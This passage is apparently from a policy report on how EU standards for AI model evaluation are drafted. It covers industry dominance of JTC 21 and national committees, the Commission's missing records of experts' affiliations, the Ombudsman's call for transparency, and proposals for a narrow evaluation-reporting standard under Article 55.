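According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of members in the national standards bodies working on AI in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). The group has an interest in showing that companies dominate, but the European Commission (2025) accepted in a letter to the group that industry supplies most participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

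That defence is partly convincing for model evaluation, because AI companies often know best how to bring out what their models can do. But there is also reason for caution, because the same companies would have to pass the tests. The Commission funds experts from universities, small companies and civil society to balance the committees, and its own staff check the final text. However, in August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible held no documents showing which organisations JTC 21's experts worked for. It is hard to see how the Commission could judge whether a committee is balanced without that information.

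The legal status of standards makes this secrecy difficult to defend. In a letter to the Commission, the European Ombudsman pointed out that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do their work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

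Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's report that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, so a company can follow every required step and still make a biased product. An evaluation standard could likewise ensure that a company tested its model carefully and reported the result honestly, but not that the model was safe enough to release.

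The Commission could request a narrow standard on running and reporting evaluations without waiting for agreement on benchmarks. It could publish the experts' affiliations from the start and set a short deadline. If the standards bodies missed the deadline and no standard was expected soon, the Commission could write its own common specifications for Article 55. It cannot do this while it puts off the request.
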